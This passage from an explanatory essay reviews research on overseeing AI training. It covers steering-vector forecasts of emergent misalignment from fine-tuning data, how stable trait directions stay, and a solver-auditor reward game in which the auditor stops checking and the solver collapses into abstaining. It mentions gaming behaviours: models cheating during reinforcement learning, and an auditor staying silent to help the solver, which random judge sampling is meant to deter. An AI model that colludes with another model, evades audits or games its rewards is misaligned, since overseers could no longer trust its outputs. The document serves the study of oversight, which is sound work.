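All four forecasts got the direction of change right, but their average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 points for assuming no change. An overseer who used them to pick the safest dataset would have chosen the insecure code dataset, which was the second worst. The best choice was the dataset of instructions with safety topics.

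The forecasts put each pair in the right order, and the secure code did slightly more damage than the insecure code. But the two code forecasts are only 0.2 points apart. With ten answers to each of 200 prompts, the standard error of a single rate is at least 1.1 points, so the correct order for the code pair could easily be luck.

Subtracting the average activation instead of adding it helps check whether a forecast is specific to the data. For the instructions with safety topics, subtracting it at a strength of 2 raised unsafe answers to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. That forecast may therefore reflect a general disturbance to the model more than the data itself. The instructions without safety topics pass the check, since adding their average raised the rate to 52.1% and subtracting it left the rate at about 40%.

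### What the average leaves out

The average activation is nearly the same whether the overseer computes it from 4 examples or 256. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage because the forecast then takes little compute. But it also means the forecast barely depends on the number of training examples. This is a serious gap in a response model, since training on 8,747 examples should change a model much more than training on 4. The forecast also stays the same if the overseer doubles the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. These omissions may be why the forecasts were too high for the two sets of 100 instructions and too low for the much larger code datasets.

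Prediction would be harder with mixed data. Every example in the preference datasets came from a biased source, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge made the task easier. If only one example in a hundred came from such a source, the average would contain a hundredth of the hidden signal. Restoring the signal to its full size would take a strength of 100 or more, but the model breaks down at about 3.

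Steering can be expected to resemble training at least some of the time, because fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector to the residual stream, which is equivalent to steering (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect. As a model trained on text from a steered teacher, its activations moved steadily towards the teacher's steering vector over the first 1,000 steps, while those of a model trained on neutral text did not.

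However, the same data can move a model in opposite directions depending on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and its activations moved towards the misalignment direction. With full fine-tuning, 0.3% were misaligned, and the activations moved slightly away from that direction. A forecast computed only from the data and the original model would be the same for both methods, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

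Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that unsafe behaviour spread most readily to other subjects when they fine-tuned only a model's earliest layers. But when they steered one of the same models, steering the middle layers had the most effect and steering the early layers had little. An overseer therefore can't assume that steering the layers she intends to train will have the same effect as training them.

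### Forecasts from other fine-tunes

If the overseer can afford a few fine-tunes, she can use their results to forecast others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared several ways to predict side effects. They fine-tuned three models to show each of 24 traits, using 50 examples per trait, and measured how the other traits changed. They then checked how closely each type of forecast matched the order of the side effects, from the largest fall to the largest rise:

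| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tune on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructions telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |

Instructions are a sensible first test because they take almost no effort to try. Putting eight examples in the prompt, which lets the data influence the activations without any training, gave a correlation of 0.67 on a base model but only 0.16 on its chat version. That is discouraging for any method that predicts the effect of training a chat model from how the model reacts to the data. Some side effects would also have been hard to guess, such as training for cooperation making models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation "remains hard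 to predict".

Mukherjee and colleagues found a more regular pattern in one trait across different subjects. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The two rates lie close to a straight line after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each rate with the matching point on a bell curve. A rate of 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1.

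Suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time and unsafe repair advice 16% of the time, and more training raises the medical rate to 84%, an increase of one unit on the probit scale. Training the three earliest layers gave a slope of 0.63 for this pair of subjects, so the repair rate would rise from −1 to −0.37 on that scale, or to about 36%. Training the three last layers gave a slope of 0.37, so the repair rate would rise to only 26%.

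When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all the layers, changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. They then fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. For one pair of subjects, OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. An overseer who used the other models' line would have greatly overestimated how far the behaviour would spread in OLMo-3. The method also requires measuring the trained model on at least one subject, so it can shorten the testing only after the model has been trained.

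Nadaf calculated how the first training update would shift a model's preference between a misaligned and an aligned answer on 75 groups of questions, then fine-tuned the model for 375 steps. The calculated shifts correlated with the later shifts at 0.77 to 0.80, but most of this correlation came from differences between the questions. Some answers were easy to move whatever the data, and the calculated shifts for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material correlated at 0.99. The first update pushed slightly harder towards misalignment with the plain insecure code, but after training, the models that had seen the teaching version gave at least as many misaligned answers. The calculation would therefore have been a poor guide to which dataset to avoid.

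### How long a direction lasts

Because developers keep training their models, an overseer would like to know whether a direction measured at one stage will still be valid at the next. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during *pretraining*, the first stage of learning from general text. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 of these copies. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, but the one for humour had barely emerged by the end.

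The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. This is a meaningful resemblance, because two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine very close to 0. The early vectors could also steer the finished chat model, though later vectors generally had a stronger effect.

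An old trait direction that has a cosine of only 0.3 with the current one isn't accurate enough for a forecast. If training moved the model 10 units along the current direction, a projection onto the old one would register only 3, and it would also pick up changes unrelated to the trait. Successful steering with the old direction is weak evidence that it matches the current one, because very different vectors can produce the same trait. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues used character descriptions, dialogues and stories to elicit evil from the same model, they got three vectors with cosines below 0.5 between them, and all three made the model more evil.

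Directions seem to change less as pretraining goes on, and at least some remain stable during reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared the directions for three concepts before and after reinforcement learning on programming problems. The cosine similarities between the old and new directions were at least 0.99, even for a model that had been able to cheat during training. An overseer could therefore have kept using the old directions to measure the new models.

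A stable direction can still lose its effect on behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied their vectors to copies of OLMo-3 from three later stages of training. The vectors for evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly after the second stage, which trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning, the third stage, weakened them only slightly more. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors taken before the model had seen 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. If an overseer measured how much behaviour changes per unit of movement before those later stages, they would overestimate the change afterwards.

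These studies also leave out the overseer's influence on which data are used. If she rejects every dataset that scores high on the sycophancy direction, the direction will have missed any sycophantic data that remain. Low scores therefore become less reassuring the more she relies on them. She would have to test some of the accepted datasets by training on them to find out how much the screen misses.

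Updating the vector takes little compute, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed only 100 generated texts per trait. Updating the estimated link between a dataset's score and the behaviour after training takes much more, because each new observation requires another fine-tuning run on the current model.

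## Adjusting rewards by trial without a fitted model

An overseer can also skip the forecast and choose the rewards by trial (model-free adjustment). Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* on a pair of language models that write and check code.

One model, the *solver*, receives a programming problem and either writes a program or abstains. The other, the *auditor*, reads the program and either writes a one-line test meant to expose a bug or abstains. The overseer most wants correct programs. Her worst outcome is a *silent failure*, a wrong program that the auditor doesn't catch. She influences these outcomes indirectly, by setting the reward each model gets for them.

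### Two incentives that pull against each other

In a simple version of the game, the solver cannot abstain and every audit reveals the truth. Suppose the solver gains g from giving a wrong answer, perhaps because a persuasive one is easier to produce, and loses L if an audit exposes it. If the auditor checks a share q of the answers, the solver's expected reward is qL − g higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The auditor gains C for catching a wrong answer, loses A on every audit, and loses a further F if the answer was correct. If a share p of the answers are correct, the auditor's expected reward from an audit is (1 − p)C − pF − A.

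The solver does best by always being correct when the first quantity is positive, and by always being wrong when it is negative. The solver mixes the two only when the quantity is zero, which happens when q = g/L. Similarly, the auditor checks some answers and skips others only when p = (C − A)/(C + F). These two shares form the game's *mixed equilibrium*, where neither model gains by changing only its own behaviour.

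With invented values of g = 0.5, L = 2, C = 1, A = 0.1 and F = 0.5, the auditor checks 25% of the answers and 60% of them are correct. If the overseer doubles the penalty L to 4, the auditor checks only 12.5% of the answers and 60% are still correct, so silent failures rise from 30% of answers to 35%. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. A harsher penalty deters the solver at first, but then the auditor finds less to catch and checks less often. To get more correct answers, the overseer has to change the auditor's rewards.

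### Why not solve for the rewards?

The formula could serve as a response model. An overseer would estimate the models' private gains and costs, then use the equations to calculate the rewards that produce the shares she wants. In the example, a catch reward of 5.5 should make 90% of the answers correct. Agarwal and colleagues do not propose this, so the comparison with a two-stage scheme is an inference from their equations. But their reasons for not relying on the equilibrium also suggest that such a scheme would fail.

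First, learning may not lead to the equilibrium. When audits are frequent, the solver becomes more careful. Auditing is then no longer worthwhile, so audits become rare and the solver becomes careless again. Suppose each model in the example repeatedly moves its share by a tenth of its current incentive. If both move at once, the shares spiral outwards, and their distance from the equilibrium roughly doubles every 47 steps. If the models take turns, the shares circle the equilibrium without getting closer. An overseer could therefore estimate every quantity in the formula perfectly and still not get the behaviour the formula predicts.

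Training may also be unable to reach the equilibrium. The formula assumes that p can take any value, but training can produce only some behaviours in a network. If a model can solve only 40% of the problems, no catch reward will make it solve 90%.

People don't follow the formula closely either. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which inspectors checked less often when penalties rose, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded more strongly than predicted.

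The answer changes again if audits make mistakes. Suppose audits mark one in five correct answers as wrong. At a catch reward of 5.5, the auditor would earn 0.6 per audit on average even if every answer were correct, so it would audit every answer. This would deter the solver if audits caught wrong answers often enough, but an overseer who had assumed perfect audits would have expected only a quarter of the answers to be audited.

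### Trying eight reward tables

In the coding experiment, the overseer's controller does not use the formula and treats the response map as a black box. It has eight *reward tables*, each a list of 12 rewards and penalties for the two models. One table is the default, and the other seven change a few of its entries, for example to reward the solver more for abstaining or to penalize the auditor more for missing a bug.

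The controller chooses among the tables by *Thompson sampling*, which balances trying less-tested options against reusing those that have worked well. It keeps each table's average score and number of tries. Before each round, it draws a random number for each table from a bell curve centred on that table's average, and uses the table with the highest draw. The curve is wide for a table with few tries and narrows as the number of tries grows.

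Suppose one table has averaged 0.27 over ten tries and another 0.20 over one try. With curves about as wide as those in the experiment, the second table would still win more than 40% of the time, because its one result could easily have been bad luck. If both averages came from 100 tries, it would win only about a fifth of the time.

The solver and the auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each of 80 rounds, the controller picked a table, and the researchers trained the solver and then the auditor for 75 steps each. The training method generates eight answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers then scored the pair on separate problems, and the controller added the score to its record for that table.

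The controller does not use a response model, so errors in one cannot affect its choice of rewards. It also scores the models after they have adapted to the rewards and to each other, so the score reflects any loss of vigilance in the auditor. However, the controller has no information about a ninth reward table until it tries it.

### Fewer wrong programs, mostly through abstention

On 200 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each, the share of attempts that ended in a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. In three comparison runs with fixed rewards, the final share was between 59.8% and 62.2%. Each method had only one training run, so the results don't show how much they would vary with a different random seed.

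To see how much of the fall came from abstention, Agarwal and colleagues prevented the trained solver from abstaining. It then failed on 58% of the problems, not far below the original 61.9%, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. The solver had apparently become only a little better at programming but much better at recognising problems it was likely to get wrong. Its forced answers failed 86% of the time on problems where it would normally have abstained.

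Most of the improvement in the overseer's score also came from the solver. The original pair scored −0.053 and the final pair scored 0.213. The final solver scored 0.176 with the original auditor, while the original solver scored only 0.085 with the final auditor. The final solver scored highest, at 0.286, with an auditor from round 22, so the auditor's later training seems to have added little. A smaller auditor can also work, as a run with a 3-billion-parameter auditor reached 0.17.

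The solver was less useful on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. It gave wrong programs on 56.75% of 400 problems, compared with 84% for the better of the fixed-reward pairs and 85.25% for the untrained model. But its overall score fell below the untrained model's. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lower score to the solver abstaining too often, because it had learned when to abstain while training on an easier mix of problems.

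That explanation seems incomplete. When the researchers forced the solver to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had abstained on, 99% of its programs were wrong. Abstaining scores 0.1, so attempting those problems could have raised the overall score only if the auditor caught most of the errors and the overseer's scoring valued a caught error above an abstention. The auditor may also have done worse on these problems. In either case, the overseer would need to check her scoring before using it on a new kind of task, because the controller optimizes whatever measure she gives it.

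### Was it the controller?

Critics of the experiment doubt that ranking third of eight in the controller's final estimates makes the default table the strong fixed baseline it was supposed to be. A table can score well in a round because of what the models learned under the other tables and still do badly if the overseer uses it from the start. The critics would rather compare the controller with a fixed table that averages all the rewards the controller used.

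The reward tables support this objection. The solver has a reason to abstain only if abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong program that isn't caught. Abstaining did not earn more in any of the three main comparison runs. The last row averages the controller's rewards over its 80 rounds.

| Training | Reward for abstaining | Reward for an uncaught wrong program | Wrong programs after training |
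|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Both models, rewards of 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Both models, default table | 0.10 | 0.10 | 59.8% |
| Both models, controller | 0.17 | 0.02 | 28.6% |

The default table penalized the solver 1 for a wrong program that the auditor caught, which should have encouraged the solver to abstain. But the auditor stopped checking, abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46, so the penalty no longer mattered. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by the growing number of correct programs, as in the simple game. However, nearly 60% of attempts on the held-out problems were still wrong at the end, so the auditor still had many to catch. It may have stopped because bugs are hard to expose with one line of code. The default table penalized the auditor 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for abstaining on a wrong program.

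The controller also seems to have learned very little about which table was best. It used each one between 8 and 11 times, when equal use would have been 10. Its final estimates ranged from 0.260 to 0.278, but the bell curves it drew from had standard deviations of at least 0.3, so by then it was choosing almost at random. Switching tables at random might have worked as well, but none of the comparison runs tested this.

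The controller used the eight tables almost equally, so the average table is close to their plain average, which anyone could have calculated before training. This undercuts the defenders' argument that a good result from the average table would still support the method because the overseer would need the controller to find that average. The argument would be convincing if the controller had used some tables much more than others.

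The fixed average table might still fail. In another run, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong program. The solver abstained on 97.5% of attempts and produced wrong programs on only 1%. This was a poor response to the reward, because attempting a problem has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above 10%. If a fixed average table led to the same collapse, that would show that the switching had prevented it.

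A response model could also have been badly wrong here. Raising one reward from 0 to 0.1 cut wrong programs from 62.2% to 1%, but correct programs almost disappeared too. Calculating the solver's best response would not have predicted this collapse, and fitting a straight line to smaller changes might not have either.

### Keeping up with models that change

The same table can have different effects in round 5 and round 70, because each round continues training the models from the previous one. The controller therefore discounts old results, as adaptive controllers do with a forgetting factor. Each result loses 10% of its weight every round, so after 22 rounds it counts for about a tenth as much as a new one.

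With this discount, the controller's whole record never carries more weight than ten new results, or slightly more than one per table. This keeps the controller responsive to drift, but is also why it couldn't distinguish between tables with similar scores.

Even with discounting, the score measures how good the models are after a round, not how much the round improved them. A table used in round 70 therefore gets credit for 69 rounds of training under other tables. Scoring the change in each round would remove this advantage, but the score rose by about 0.27 over the whole run, or 0.003 a round on average, and such small changes would be hard to distinguish from noise.

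The controller also has to change the rewards more slowly than the models learn. If it switches tables before the models have adapted, the score reflects the previous table as much as the current one. Agarwal and colleagues compared three schedules with nearly the same total amount of training:

- 40 rounds with 150 steps for each model
- 80 rounds with 75 steps for each model
- 160 rounds with 38 steps for each model

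The first schedule gave the best final score and the last gave the worst, although each had only one run. A slower schedule gives the controller fewer results to learn from, but each is more informative. It also leaves the overseer with bad rewards for longer when she picks the wrong table.

One continuous run supplied all 80 results, which took much less computing than starting a new run for each. The run used about 40 H100-hours for training and 20 for evaluation. However, the controller was choosing among only eight tables. If each of the 12 rewards could take just two values, there would be 4,096 tables, and trying each once would take as many rounds as 51 such runs, or about 3,000 H100-hours. As with the bandit methods for performative prediction, having many adjustable parts is a reason to fit a model, even a slightly wrong one.

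The researchers chose the eight tables by hand, so the method still depended on their ideas about how the models would respond. A controller can't select a good table that isn't on its list.

### Answers that nobody can check

Programs are unusually easy to check because the researchers can run them against known tests. Critics argue that the method assumes the hardest part of alignment is already solved. Many training methods will work if an overseer can reliably judge every answer. Otherwise, she has to care about how the system behaves where nobody can judge it, which depends on what it has learned to value or how its training generalises. Defenders answer that incentives between models provide an additional training signal and don't have to replace other methods. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. Agarwal and colleagues say that their approach needs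 an outside source of verdicts and doesn't solve the problem of getting reliable ones.

They do propose a way to use an expensive judge sparingly. The judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest, which the models can't predict. An auditor that stays silent to avoid work or to help the solver therefore risks a penalty if the judge finds an unflagged error.

The overseer has to correct her score for this sampling. If the judge reviews 5% of the unflagged answers, each reviewed answer should count 20 times. The corrected score is right on average but noisy, since each silent failure in the sample counts as 20. The random sample also can't correct the judge's own mistakes. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the controller will favour tables that produce it, just as the biased actor's overseer trusted a gauge that missed part of the bias.

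### Incentives that ignore how the agents learn

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that falls between fitting a full response model and blind trial, and uses only local information. An operator sets a tax or subsidy for each of several agents while the agents are still learning how to act. The operator doesn't know how they learn and doesn't estimate how they would respond to other incentives.

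Instead, she calculates each agent's *externality*, the difference between what a small increase in its action costs society and what it costs the agent. She then moves the agent's tax part of the way towards that number. If the taxes stop changing, each agent pays exactly the cost it imposes on others, so its own best choice is also the best choice for society.

If the overseer's loss counts as the cost to society, the update for the biased actor is the earlier feedback rule, which adds a share of each miss to the charge. With a large fixed share, the charge could overshoot forever. Maheshwari and colleagues shrink the share over time, so in this example it eventually becomes small enough to prevent this for any strength k of the actor's own preference.

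Their road example shows how the method can succeed where trying small changes fails. One unit of traffic chooses between two roads, and the travel time on each road equals its traffic, so an even split is best. If the toll on road 1 is 2 and road 2 is free, everyone takes road 2. Changing either toll slightly has no effect on traffic, so an operator who looks for small changes that reduce travel time finds none and stops. The externality is 0 on road 1 and 1 on road 2. If the operator repeatedly moves each toll a tenth of the way towards that road's current externality, some drivers return to road 1 after four updates. Both tolls eventually approach 0.5, and the traffic splits evenly.

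A collapsed solver is stuck in a similar way. If all eight of its answers to a prompt are abstentions, they all earn the same reward, so there are no differences in reward to learn from. Small changes to the reward table therefore have no effect.

The externality rule would be hard to apply to such a solver, though. A road operator can calculate the externality from the traffic and how quickly travel time rises with it. For a language model, the overseer would need to know how much the model itself would lose by abstaining slightly more often, and nobody can read that from its weights. She could infer it from the current rewards if the model had settled on its best response, but the collapsed solver clearly hadn't.

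The guarantees also hold only if the agents have exactly one equilibrium under each set of incentives and reach it when the incentives stay fixed. The incentives must change ever more slowly compared with the agents' learning. Even then, Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence on general road networks only from a starting point near the best tolls. These results don't cover the solver and the auditor, because the two may circle their equilibrium forever.

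The shrinking updates also work poorly when the system changes over time. If the operator moves the tolls by 1/n of the gap in round n, then in round 1,000 she corrects only a thousandth of any new error. A fixed share would let her follow a changing system, but the proof that the tolls settle would no longer apply.
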